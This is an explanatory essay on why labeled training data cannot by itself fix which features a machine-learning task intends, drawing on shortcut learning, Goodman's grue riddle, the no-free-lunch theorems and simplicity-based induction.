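# Why labeled data alone cannot determine which features a task intends

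## What a finite set of labels fixes and what it leaves open

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to sort things from examples that people have already sorted. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails, mark each one as spam or not spam, and run a learning program on the collection. This produces a rule for marking new emails. However, many different rules reproduce every mark in the collection but disagree about other emails, a situation known as underdetermination. The marks alone therefore do not determine which properties of an email the developers meant the filter to use.

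Each email is an input, and the mark on it is its label. A feature is a property of an input that a rule can use. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos describes a spam filter in which feature j is 1 if the jth word of the dictionary appears in the email and 0 otherwise. A decision rule is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including those nobody has seen.

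The learning program works from a set of labeled examples called the training set. A program that memorized these examples would get all of them right, so developers hold back other labeled examples as a test set and check the rule on those. They usually create the two sets by splitting one collection at random, so both come from the same source. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

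### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a rule can use three yes-or-no features, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. A decision rule assigns one of two labels to each input, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible rules. In *Feasibility of Learning*, a lecture from National Taiwan University, Lin labels five of the eight inputs and lists the rules that fit all five labels. Each of the other three inputs could have either label, so 2^3 = 8 rules remain. The table shows Lin's five labels, written as "yes" and "no", with three of the eight rules.

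| Features 1, 2, 3 | Training label | Rule P: exactly one feature present | Rule Q: an odd number present | Rule R: feature 1 present, or exactly one of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | no | no | no | no |
| 0 0 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 1 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 1 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 1 0 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 0 1 | none | no | no | yes |
| 1 1 0 | none | no | no | yes |
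| 1 1 1 | none | no | yes | yes |

*Is Learning Feasible?* (Chan, 2020) uses the same five labels and adds a sixth, "no" for the input 1 0 1. This label rules out rule R and cuts the number of fitting rules from eight to four. Rules P and Q both still fit, and they differ only on the input 1 1 1. Each further label halves the number again, and it reaches one only when every possible input has a label.

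In general, d yes-or-no features make 2^d possible inputs, and 2^(2^d − n) rules fit any n distinct labeled inputs. A second copy of an email that already has a label removes no rule. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the result for any number of possible labels and add that the fitting rules split evenly among the labels at every input outside the training set. Tom Mitchell explains the two-label case in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his textbook *Machine Learning*. Every fitting rule that answers "yes" on an unlabeled input has a twin that answers "no" on that input and is otherwise identical, so the twin fits the training set equally well. A vote among all the fitting rules therefore ties on every unlabeled input.

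Adding labels rules out some rules but can still leave a huge number that fit. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. If people label a million distinct ones, they cover more than 95 percent of the inputs and leave 48,576 unlabeled. The number of rules that fit those labels is 2^48,576, which has 14,623 digits. In real tasks, labels cover a far smaller share of the possible inputs. For 100 yes-or-no features, Domingos calculates that even a trillion examples would cover only about 10^−18 of them.

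Learning is still possible. Nearly all of the 2^48,576 rules are patternless lists of answers, and no practical learning program treats them the same as the rest. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same data. Because so many rules fit the same labels, this preference must come from something other than the labels. Mitchell's chapter gives an example of a strong bias, in a program that predicts on which days a friend enjoys a water sport. Six features of the weather and the water give 96 possible days and hence 2^96 rules, but the program considers only the 973 that list required values, such as "sunny, with strong wind". Such a restriction can work well because, as Domingos points out, the tasks people care about are not a random draw from all mathematically possible ones, and assumptions as general as "similar inputs have similar labels"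 often suffice.

Even a sensible bias often leaves more than one candidate. Rules P and Q above, for example, are both short and orderly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemiology in which the only unknowns are the rate β at which a disease spreads and the average time D that a patient stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days fits exactly as well as a β of 0.4 per day with a D of 5 days. D'Amour and colleagues plot two pairs of values that match the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

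### The two-by-two grid

The simplest case of this kind has two features with two values each. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) uses colored shapes as an example. The training set contains red squares, labeled A, and blue circles, labeled B, but no blue squares or red circles.

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Training examples, all labeled A | No examples. Color rule: A. Shape rule: B |
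| **Blue** | No examples. Color rule: B. Shape rule: A | Training examples, all labeled B |

A rule based on color explains every label in this training set, and so does a rule based on shape. A training set is ambiguous when two features always occur together in it, so that the labels fit either one. With two features and two of the four cells labeled, 2^(4 − 2) = 4 rules fit. Besides the color rule and the shape rule, one rule answers A only when the object is both red and square, and another answers A when it is either. Philosophers might call these last two grue-like, after Nelson Goodman's invented color word "grue", because each matches a natural rule on all the data so far and differs from it on another class of inputs.

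The same grid can describe tasks much richer than sorting shapes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In the training data, the instruction for task A always comes with one camera viewpoint and the instruction for task B with another. A control program could carry out every trained task correctly by using the viewpoint and ignoring the words. Researchers have since filled the grid with many other pairs of features to find out which feature in each pair a model picks up.

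### Why a test set from the same source cannot separate the rules

Suppose the developers collect 10,000 images of red squares and blue circles and hold back 2,000 at random for testing. The held-back images are also red squares and blue circles, so the color rule and the shape rule both label all 2,000 correctly. Both rules would still get every image right if the developers held back more images or collected another million in the same way.

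The mathematics of testing explains why. The quantity that a test set estimates is the expected error, which is the average error over everything the source produces. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where f is the decision rule, X is an input from the source, Y is its label, and ℓ measures the error. In the simplest version, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each kind of input then counts in proportion to how often the source produces it. If the source never produces a blue square, answers on blue squares have a weight of zero. Two rules that differ only on blue squares and red circles have exactly the same expected error.

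A test set can give a very good estimate of a rule's expected error. Lin and Chan both rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a rule chosen without looking at the test set. The probability that the error rate on N test examples differs from the expected error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²N). With 10,000 test examples, the chance of being off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. This guarantee protects against a rule that has merely memorized its training set, and it holds for both the color rule and the shape rule.

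The 2,000 held-back images could not distinguish between the rules that fit the training set, but an input from one of the empty cells can, because those rules give it different labels. Tamkin and colleagues call such an input a disambiguating example. If someone who knows the task labels one blue square A, that eliminates the color rule and the rule that requires both red and square. The shape rule and the "red or square" rule remain, and a red circle labeled B eliminates the latter. These two examples leave only the shape rule, whereas a million examples from the filled cells would eliminate none of the four. Random sampling from the original source will never produce these examples, so somebody has to think of the missing combination, find or make an instance of it, and know what label it should have.

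Real datasets rarely leave a cell completely empty. Waterbirds, one of the datasets that Tamkin and colleagues use, consists of photographs of birds edited onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of the landbirds appear on land and 95 percent of the waterbirds on water. On test images with the same proportions, a perfect bird rule would score 100 percent and a pure background rule 95 percent, so a test set from the same source can in principle distinguish them. But the gap is only 5 points, and a program that uses the bird but misjudges 7 percent of the photographs would score 93 percent, below the background rule. On test images where half of the backgrounds mismatch the bird, the background rule's score falls to 50 percent.

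Sometimes a test on data from the same source as the training data favors an unintended rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patients that the photographs don't show. If so, the rule with the lowest error on those photographs would have to use the ink, but the ink would be missing when the program was used to help make a diagnosis.

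### Shortcuts, artifacts and benchmark scores

An intended feature is one that the people who set a task meant a system to use. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the training data and on test data from the same source but uses unintended features. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitting rule gets the training examples right but fails on new examples from the same source, so an ordinary test set exposes it. A shortcut passes that test and fails only when the inputs change systematically.

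Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a set of images of stars and moons in which the stars are always larger and always sit in the top right or bottom left corner. At least three rules classify these images correctly: going by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. Adding images with randomized sizes would rule out pixel counting but leave the choice between shape and position open. They remark that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", even though people often have firm expectations. The same training set of colored shapes could be meant to teach a model to recognize squares, which makes the color rule the shortcut, or red things, which makes the shape rule the shortcut.

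An artifact is a correlation in a dataset between a feature and a label that reflects how the dataset was made rather than the task. If the squares are red only because the photographer had no blue ones, the link between red and label A is an artifact, and a color rule that exploits it is a shortcut. Gathering more data by the same procedure reproduces the artifact, as *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows for a simple model of biased data collection. The paper also proposes a much broader test for language tasks, which counts any statistically detectable correlation between a single feature and the label as an artifact. It is not always obvious whether a correlation reflects the task or the way the data was collected. Cows stand on grass more often than on beaches, so even carefully collected cow photographs can support a rule that relies on grass.

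This matters to people who make benchmarks, the public tests researchers use to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a benchmark as consisting of a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a way of scoring, and a public ranking. They say a score can be read as an estimate of expected error if the evaluation data are independent of the model, are a random sample from one source, and are large enough in number. To claim that a model has the ability the benchmark is named after, researchers need further assumptions that don't follow from the score. A high score shows that training found one of the rules that fit the labels, but not which one.

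D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stress tests, which probe a model on inputs designed to reveal the rule behind its answers. In one type, a tester changes a property of an input that should not affect the answer, such as by repainting a red square blue, and checks whether the answer changes. In another, the tester scores the model separately on subgroups of the test data, although this helps only if the subgroups that matter contain some examples. Stress tests presuppose that the benchmark's makers have decided which features the model should use, and many never write this decision down. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found that only 53.4 percent of the benchmarks had a justification from their makers for why they were valid measures of the ability in question.

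## The argument that a dataset cannot identify its own task

Grue-like rules take their name from the new riddle of induction, a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1940s. The puzzle is about scientific evidence, but it has the same structure as choosing among rules that fit a training set. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The old riddle was David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what justifies such reasoning. Goodman asked instead which of the many patterns in the observed cases people may extend to new ones.

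### Marbles and emeralds

In *A Query on Confirmation*, Goodman (1946) imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl for 99 days, ending on VE Day, when the Second World War ended in Europe. Every marble is red, so we expect the 100th to be red too. Now let "S" mean "drawn by VE Day and red, or drawn later and not red". All 99 marbles are also S. If their being red supports the prediction that the next marble will be red, then their being S should support the prediction that the next marble will be S, and therefore not red. Nobody would make the second prediction, but under the formal theories of evidence that Rudolf Carnap, Carl Hempel and others were developing at the time, the 99 draws supported both predictions equally.

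A predicate is a term, such as "red", that is true of some things and false of others. Goodman called a predicate projectible if people may properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. The problem was to find a general rule that tells projectible predicates from the rest. The definition of S does not need a date. Goodman gave another version in which S means "red and not marble 100, or marble 100 and not red", where the number only identifies the marble.

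The same paper shows that the strength of the evidence can depend on how people describe it. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses, an observer predicts two non-red balls followed by a red one. A third of the balls have been red, so if the observer records the tosses one by one, the formula Goodman was testing gives this prediction a score of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15 percent. If the observer records them in groups of three, all 32 groups have had the predicted pattern, and the score is 100 percent. Grouping can also mislead. If the 96 balls had come in no particular order, an observer could treat them as one long group, and the formula would give a score of 100 percent to the prediction that the next 96 balls will repeat that order exactly.

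In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman replaced the marbles with emeralds. A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. The definition of bleen swaps the two colors. No stone has to change color at t to be grue or bleen. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined after t, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

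### Why the definition of grue does not give it away

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. He was replying to the objection that "grue" is a trick word because its definition mentions a time, whereas "green" names a color.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | grue | bleen |
| **Blue** | bleen | grue |

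Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires mentioning t, but so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen": a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The two definitions have the same form, so their form gives no reason to prefer one pair of words. Preferring green as the simpler hypothesis has the same problem, because simplicity also seems to depend on the choice of language, as Scorzato (2025) discusses in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. Scorzato proposes a way around this but acknowledges that no solution has won wide acceptance in 70 years.

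The philosopher Richard Swinburne suggested a difference between green and grue that remains even though each can be defined in terms of the other. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but cannot tell whether it is grue. Swinburne therefore gave priority to predicates that people can check without knowing where or when a thing is. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, object that this rule excludes good inferences and allows bad ones. "Born in France" refers to a particular place, yet a random sample is a good way to estimate how many members of a group were born there. For a bad inference that the rule allows, one can describe each thing in the sample in so much detail that nothing else fits, then form the predicate "fits the first description, or the second, and so on, or is blue". Everything in the sample satisfies this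 predicate, and generalizing it to all things implies that everything outside the sample is blue. In machine learning, the equivalent is a rule that memorizes the training set and gives arbitrary answers to all other inputs.

Goodman's own answer was that when two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, we should prefer the one whose predicates are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more in past predictions. People have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" wins. This gives the right verdict on emeralds, but it relies on human habits, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) notes that these habits might be an accident of history. W. V. Quine argued from evolution in 1969 that our sense of similarity is probably not arbitrary, since our ancestors survived partly by noticing useful similarities,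 such as the one between green things. Neither answer helps a learning program that receives only labeled examples, because the labels don't show which predicates people have used or why.

### Jackson's condition

In "Grue" (1975), Frank Jackson argued that people can project any predicate, provided that the things in the sample would still have had the property if nobody had sampled them. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, applies this test to an examined green emerald. "Green" passes because the emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but "grue" fails because an unexamined green emerald is not grue.

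Jackson's condition also rules out some ordinary mistakes. A diner who has only seen lobsters on plates might conclude that all lobsters are red. Most lobsters turn red when a cook boils them, so the ones on the plates would not have been red if they had stayed in the sea. The diner needs to know about the boiling to see the problem, and seeing more red lobsters on plates would not reveal it. Applying the condition therefore requires knowing how the sample came about and how that process affects the things in it.

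Critics including Adina Roskies and Christopher Dorst reply that a believer in grue could use the same test to reach the opposite verdict. This person would say that the emerald would have been blue, and therefore grue, if nobody had examined it. Warren answers that such a person must believe that a stone's color depends on whether anyone looks at it, which everything we know about minerals and light counts against. If the person instead accepts all of our physics but has a strange notion of which imaginary situations resemble the real one, Warren argues that they no longer mean what we mean by "would". This is a good defense of "green", but it relies on a whole scientific picture of the world, which nobody could derive from a list of examined emeralds.

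Thorn and Schurz think something like Jackson's condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the predicate built from detailed descriptions can pass it. They instead identify two conditions under which projecting "green" is reliable and projecting "grue" is not. The sample must be random, and drawing a thing into the sample must not change its other properties. Suppose there are 1,000 emeralds, of which 900 are green and 100 are blue, and call a stone grue if it is green and in the sample or blue and outside it. A random sample of 100 will contain about 90 green stones, all of them grue. Of the 900 stones left over, about 90 percent are green, but only the blue ones, about 10 percent, are grue.

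This result supports predictions about other examples from the same source. But a company's emails from this year are not a random sample of next year's emails, even if the developers choose among them at random.

### A grue-like rule for film reviews

Sentiment classification is the task of labeling a text as positive or negative. Suppose developers collect 50,000 film reviews, all in English, and label each one. Let s be the natural rule, which matches all the labels and treats reviews in other languages the same way. A grue-like rule g is easy to build from it:

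g(x) = s(x) if review x is in English, and the opposite of s(x) if it is not.

Rule g also matches all 50,000 labels, but it marks an enthusiastic review in Finnish as negative. Collecting more English reviews would not help to refute it, since s and g give the same answer to each one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this precise:

new odds of s over g = old odds × (probability of the label if s is right ÷ probability of the label if g is right).

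For an English review, the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1. If a developer considered s a thousand times as likely as g before seeing any reviews, the odds are still a thousand to one after 50,000 reviews, and would be after 50 million. The developer may be right to dismiss g, but the labels provide no evidence for choosing s over it.

A single correctly labeled Finnish review would rule out g. But another rule flips only on Estonian reviews, and another only on reviews of films not yet made. If a rule flips only on reviews written after the program goes into use, developers cannot find an example in advance that rules it out.

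Goodman's symmetry also applies here. Suppose a spreadsheet has one column for the language of each review and another that is 1 if the review expresses praise and 0 if it doesn't. Someone could replace the praise column with one that has the same value for English reviews and the opposite value for all others. This loses no information, because the old column can be recovered from the new one and the language. In the new spreadsheet, g depends on only one column, while s depends on two.

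Rule g is artificial, but a grue-like rule doesn't have to be. Suppose that all 50,000 reviewers wrote sincerely. A rule based on whether the words are complimentary and a rule based on whether the reviewer liked the film could then agree on every review. They would give different labels to a sarcastic review such as "A triumph. I only fell asleep twice."

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which extend this kind of construction to every possible learning program. The proofs start from the fact that, for every unseen input, half the rules that fit a training set give one label and half give the other. The theorems compare how well different programs do on unseen inputs, averaged over all possible ways of labeling those inputs.

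*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal that are either tasty or not. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. The training set covers six kinds, so the other two can be labeled in four ways. Suppose a program predicts "not tasty" for one of the unseen kinds and "tasty" for the other. It gets both right under one labeling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. Its average error is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1) / 4 = 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip. Any other pair of predictions gives the same average. The general theorem is that every learning program has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside the training set if all labelings are equally likely.

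This applies even to programs that seem absurd. Developers often choose among learning programs by holding back part of the data and picking the program that does best on that part, a method called cross-validation. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) considers a scientist who always picks the program that does worst instead. Averaged over all possible labelings, this scientist does just as well on unseen inputs as one who uses cross-validation.

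The main objection is to the averaging. If all labelings are equally likely, the label of every unseen input is in effect a separate coin toss, and the labels already collected carry no information about it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, which describes this assumption as the definition of a random universe where learning is impossible, and they add that nobody has given a good reason to believe that we live in one. Wolpert does not claim that we do. He describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, and in his 1996 paper he explicitly denies that all programs perform equally well in practice. But he maintains that anyone who prefers one program to another must be assuming something about which labelings are likely.

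Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker theorem that does not need averaging. Every program that takes only data as input performs badly in some situation where another such program performs well. Each therefore has an inductive bias that suits only some situations.

### Hume's problem or Goodman's?

Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the no-free-lunch theorems formalize Goodman's riddle, not Hume's problem, to which machine learning researchers, including Wolpert and Domingos, have often traced them. Hume doubted that past observations justify any conclusion about unobserved cases, whereas the theorems, according to Lauc, show that the same observations support too many conclusions. The proof pairs every concept C with a concept C′, related to it as "grue" is to "green", that gives the same labels inside the training set and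 the opposite labels outside it. If a program's accuracy on cases outside the training set is above one half when C is true, it is below one half by the same amount when C′ is true.

Lauc acknowledges that Goodman wanted to distinguish good predicates from bad ones, while Wolpert wanted to show that no algorithm is best for every problem. Goodman also needed only one odd predicate, whereas the theorems cover all concepts and all learning programs. To bring the two arguments closer, Lauc restates the riddle as the claim that any method of induction is right half the time when averaged over all possible languages, meaning ways of dividing the world into predicates. This holds only if the set of languages meets a symmetry condition, and Lauc notes that only a tiny fraction of possible sets meet the corresponding condition in the theorems.

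Lauc is right about how the proof works, but Wolpert's conclusion is still close to Hume, since it concerns whether anyone can justify a learning method without assumptions about the world. *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology* (Li, 2023) divides Goodman's riddle into three problems, which helps keep the issues apart. The first is that several results can fit the same data equally well, the second is that these results can make opposite predictions, and the third is that no method beats the others when averaged over every possible dataset and task. Only the third corresponds to the no-free-lunch theorems. The first two alone can leave a dataset's task undetermined, so the argument about tasks does not depend on treating all labelings as equally likely.

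### Unseen facts and unstated intentions

Applying Goodman's riddle to datasets can obscure a difference between emeralds and tasks. The next emerald has a color regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If two people disagree about whether it will be green or blue, they can settle that factual question by digging it up and looking.

The sarcastic film review is different because two people can read all of it, know that the reviewer hated the film, and still disagree about whether its label should be "positive" or "negative". The right label is "negative" if the developers meant it to describe the reviewer's opinion, but "positive" if they meant it to describe the wording, perhaps because they were studying how often people use complimentary language. Examining the review more closely will not settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what the developers meant.

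Many tasks have both gaps. Suppose a hospital wants a program to recognize cancer in photographs of skin. A biopsy can usually establish whether a lesion is cancerous, which is a fact about the patient. But what the hospital meant determines whether the labels were supposed to record biopsy results or doctors' suspicions. If the doctors' suspicions were always correct in the training set, the labels would be the same either way.

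Labeling every possible input closes only one of the two gaps. Suppose someone labels every triangle with three equal sides "yes" and every other triangle "no". In ordinary plane geometry, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so even an infinite table with a label for every triangle could not show whether "yes" was meant for equal sides or for equal angles. Both features produce the same label for every triangle, so in the strict sense there is only one decision rule, but there are two candidates for the intended feature.

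As long as the inputs are triangles, it makes no difference whether the labeler meant equal sides or equal angles, because a triangle has either both features or neither. The difference matters if somebody later applies the same labels to four-sided figures. A rhombus that is not a square has equal sides and unequal angles, and a rectangle that is not a square has equal angles and unequal sides, so the two features give opposite answers. The table of triangles was complete only for the inputs its maker had in mind. To extend it, someone has to know which feature the maker meant, or choose one. A written instruction could help, although people would then have to agree on how to interpret it.

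Jackson's condition addresses only the gap about facts. In the earlier training set of red squares labeled A and blue circles labeled B, any particular red square would still have been red and square if nobody had put it in the set. Both properties meet the condition, so it gives no reason to think that A was meant for one and not the other.

### Features that only networks can use

So far, the competing features have been ones that people can recognize. Buckner asks what happens to Goodman's riddle when a neural network relies on features that people cannot recognize. The question arises from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda in ways that no human could see, and a network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

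Such errors may come from features that people cannot recognize, and not, as many researchers assumed, from overfitting to random quirks of the training set. Buckner discusses evidence for this from 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, natural images. When the researchers removed the unrecognizable features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate on natural images. At least some of these features are therefore real patterns that help to predict the labels of new images.

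This challenges the replies to Goodman. Unlike a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, "green" is well entrenched, and our ancestors had reason to notice it. Yet Quine's appeal to evolution gave a reason to trust the similarities that people notice, not a reason to think that all others are useless. Quine also expected mature sciences to leave the everyday sense of similarity behind. Buckner therefore takes seriously the possibility that some of the networks' features are projectible. He speculates that the success of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, may depend on such features. In its first competition, AlphaFold beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins.

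A feature can help with prediction without belonging to the thing people want to study. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light came from, but it was produced by the camera and was not part of the scene. Buckner calls this kind of by-product of a processing method an artifact, and suggests that some of the networks' features may be artifacts too. To find out, researchers could check whether very different kinds of networks pick up the same feature, or whether changing the feature in the world has the expected effects. Even then, Buckner thinks the answer will depend partly on the purpose of the investigation. J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, and there they are part of what the audience is supposed to see.

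The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues address the gap about facts by showing that the features carry over to new natural images, but they do not address the gap about intention. Someone who asks for a program that recognizes pandas may only want correct labels on ordinary photographs, in which case any feature that achieves this will do. Or they may want the program to recognize pandas by the features that make an animal look like a panda to us.

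### What the argument proves

Suppose two groups of people label the same red squares A and the same blue circles B, but one group means to sort by shape and the other by color. Their datasets are identical, so any procedure that takes only the dataset as input, however fast or sophisticated, must produce the same rule for both. The first group wants a blue square labeled A and the second wants it labeled B, so the rule will be wrong for at least one of them.

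The proof leaves open how often a program will be wrong and whether an unintended rule will cause errors. If 95 of every 100 groups who collect such a dataset mean to sort by shape, a program that always picks the shape rule will find the intended rule 95 times out of 100. And if no blue square or red circle ever turns up, the color rule will give correct answers whether a group meant to sort by shape or by color. The proof is therefore compatible with many programs working well, and it gives no reason to expect them to fail.

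The argument also applies only to procedures that use nothing but the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods also take a set of candidate rules, which people choose for the problem at hand. One such method picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training set. If the set of candidates is suitably limited and the training examples are a large enough random sample, learning theory guarantees that the chosen rule will probably do almost as well as the best candidate on new examples from the same source. To be sure of getting the intended rule this way, people have to supply a set that contains it and leaves out unintended rules that fit the data equally well.

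## The view that simplicity selects the intended rule

People could program a learner to prefer the simplest rule that fits the labels, rather than choosing a set of candidate rules for every problem. Philosophers call this principle Occam's razor. If the simplest rule is the intended one, it does not matter that an enormous number of other rules also fit. In the film-review example, the grue-like rule g applies the natural rule s and then reverses the answer for reviews that are not in English, so a learner that prefers simple rules would seem to have a good reason to choose s.

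### Simplicity as program length

To apply the principle, a learner needs a way to measure simplicity. In the 1960s, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes this as

K(x) = min {ℓ(p) : U(p) = x},

where x is a string of symbols that represents the object, U is in effect a fixed programming language, p is a program, and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares two numbers with a thousand digits each. One consists of a thousand 9s, so a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, and the shortest program that prints it has to contain the number itself. The complexity of a decision rule is the length of the shortest program that computes its labels.

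Few strings have short programs because there are few short programs. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of zeros and ones of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. The same is true of labelings, so nearly all the labelings that the no-free-lunch theorems average over have no pattern for a program to learn.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the labels in real datasets are far from random. They used trained neural networks to compress these labels. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, an efficient code can store that label in about 0.07 bits, whereas a plain list needs a full bit for each yes-or-no label. The total also includes the size of the network, because the labels can't be decoded without it. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard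 collections of small photographs, the total was still well below the length of the plain list, which would almost never happen with random labels.

They also argue that neural networks favor simple patterns. In one experiment, they generated sequences from formulas that used only the number 2, the position in the sequence, addition, multiplication, and division that drops the remainder. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version favored simple sequences more than a much smaller version did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings produced simple sequences of zeros and ones far more often than chance would.

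Learning theory connects this preference with accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule f satisfies

R(f) ≤ r(f) + √[(K(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where R(f) is the expected error, r(f) is the error rate on the training set, and n is the number of randomly drawn training examples. (K here is a version of the measure in which no program is the beginning of another.) If a rule with a 1,000-bit program fits all 50,000 film reviews, its expected error is below 8.4 percent with 95 percent confidence.

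Suppose s is this rule and g takes 100 more bits. The bound for g is 8.8 percent, almost as good as the bound for s. Both bounds are correct, because both rules label new English reviews well. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems on which a learner generalizes poorly from failures on inputs from a different source. Their evidence is a strong argument against concluding from the no-free-lunch theorems that each problem needs its own specially designed learner. But to choose s over g, a learner has to rely on the 100-bit difference, which depends on how people measure length.

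### A language in which grue is simpler

Suppose two small programming languages have eight words each, so that every word takes three bits. Both have the words IF and EARLY, where EARLY is true of a stone examined before time t. Language A also has GREEN and BLUE, while language B has GRUE and BLEEN. In language A, "IF EARLY GREEN BLUE" means that a stone is green if examined before t and blue otherwise.

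| Hypothesis | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | GREEN (3 bits) | IF EARLY GRUE BLEEN (12 bits) |
| All emeralds are grue | IF EARLY GREEN BLUE (12 bits) | GRUE (3 bits) |

If each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−length), a user of language A considers green 2^9 = 512 times as likely as grue, while a user of language B assigns the opposite odds. Neth (2022) makes the same point in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* using Python, where a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language with different basic operations, the second program is shorter.

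The main reply relies on the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages P and Q, there is a constant c such that

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because anyone can run a program for P in Q by putting an interpreter in front of it, a program in Q that carries out P's instructions. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is. For an object whose shortest program takes a billion bits, a constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters. But the two hypotheses about emeralds are short. The length of each changes by only 9 bits between languages A and B, which the theorem allows, and that is enough to reverse their order.

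Evidence can outweigh the constant if it includes cases on which the hypotheses disagree. Suppose an observer who uses language B starts with odds of 1 to 512 for green over grue, and mistakes green for blue, or blue for green, one time in ten. Stones examined before t leave the odds unchanged, but each stone first examined after t that looks green multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Three such stones bring the odds to 729 to 512, and six bring them to more than a thousand to one.

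In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs. Its defenders point out that predictors based on different programming languages converge as data accumulate, but no fixed number of observations guarantees this. *Law without law* (2017) considers a grue-like property that flips only after some very large number of observations, N, and notes that an observer who has made fewer than N cannot rely on the convergence theorem to choose between it and the ordinary property. The theorem also covers only the data that the learner goes on to receive. Two learners who receive only English reviews can come to agree about all of them and still disagree about Finnish ones.

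Nobody can use Solomonoff's method exactly, because no program can compute it. Neth shows that computable approximations to it do not always converge with one another. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives a short proof, based on an argument by Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence of zeros and ones that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program computes the predictor's forecast and adds the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

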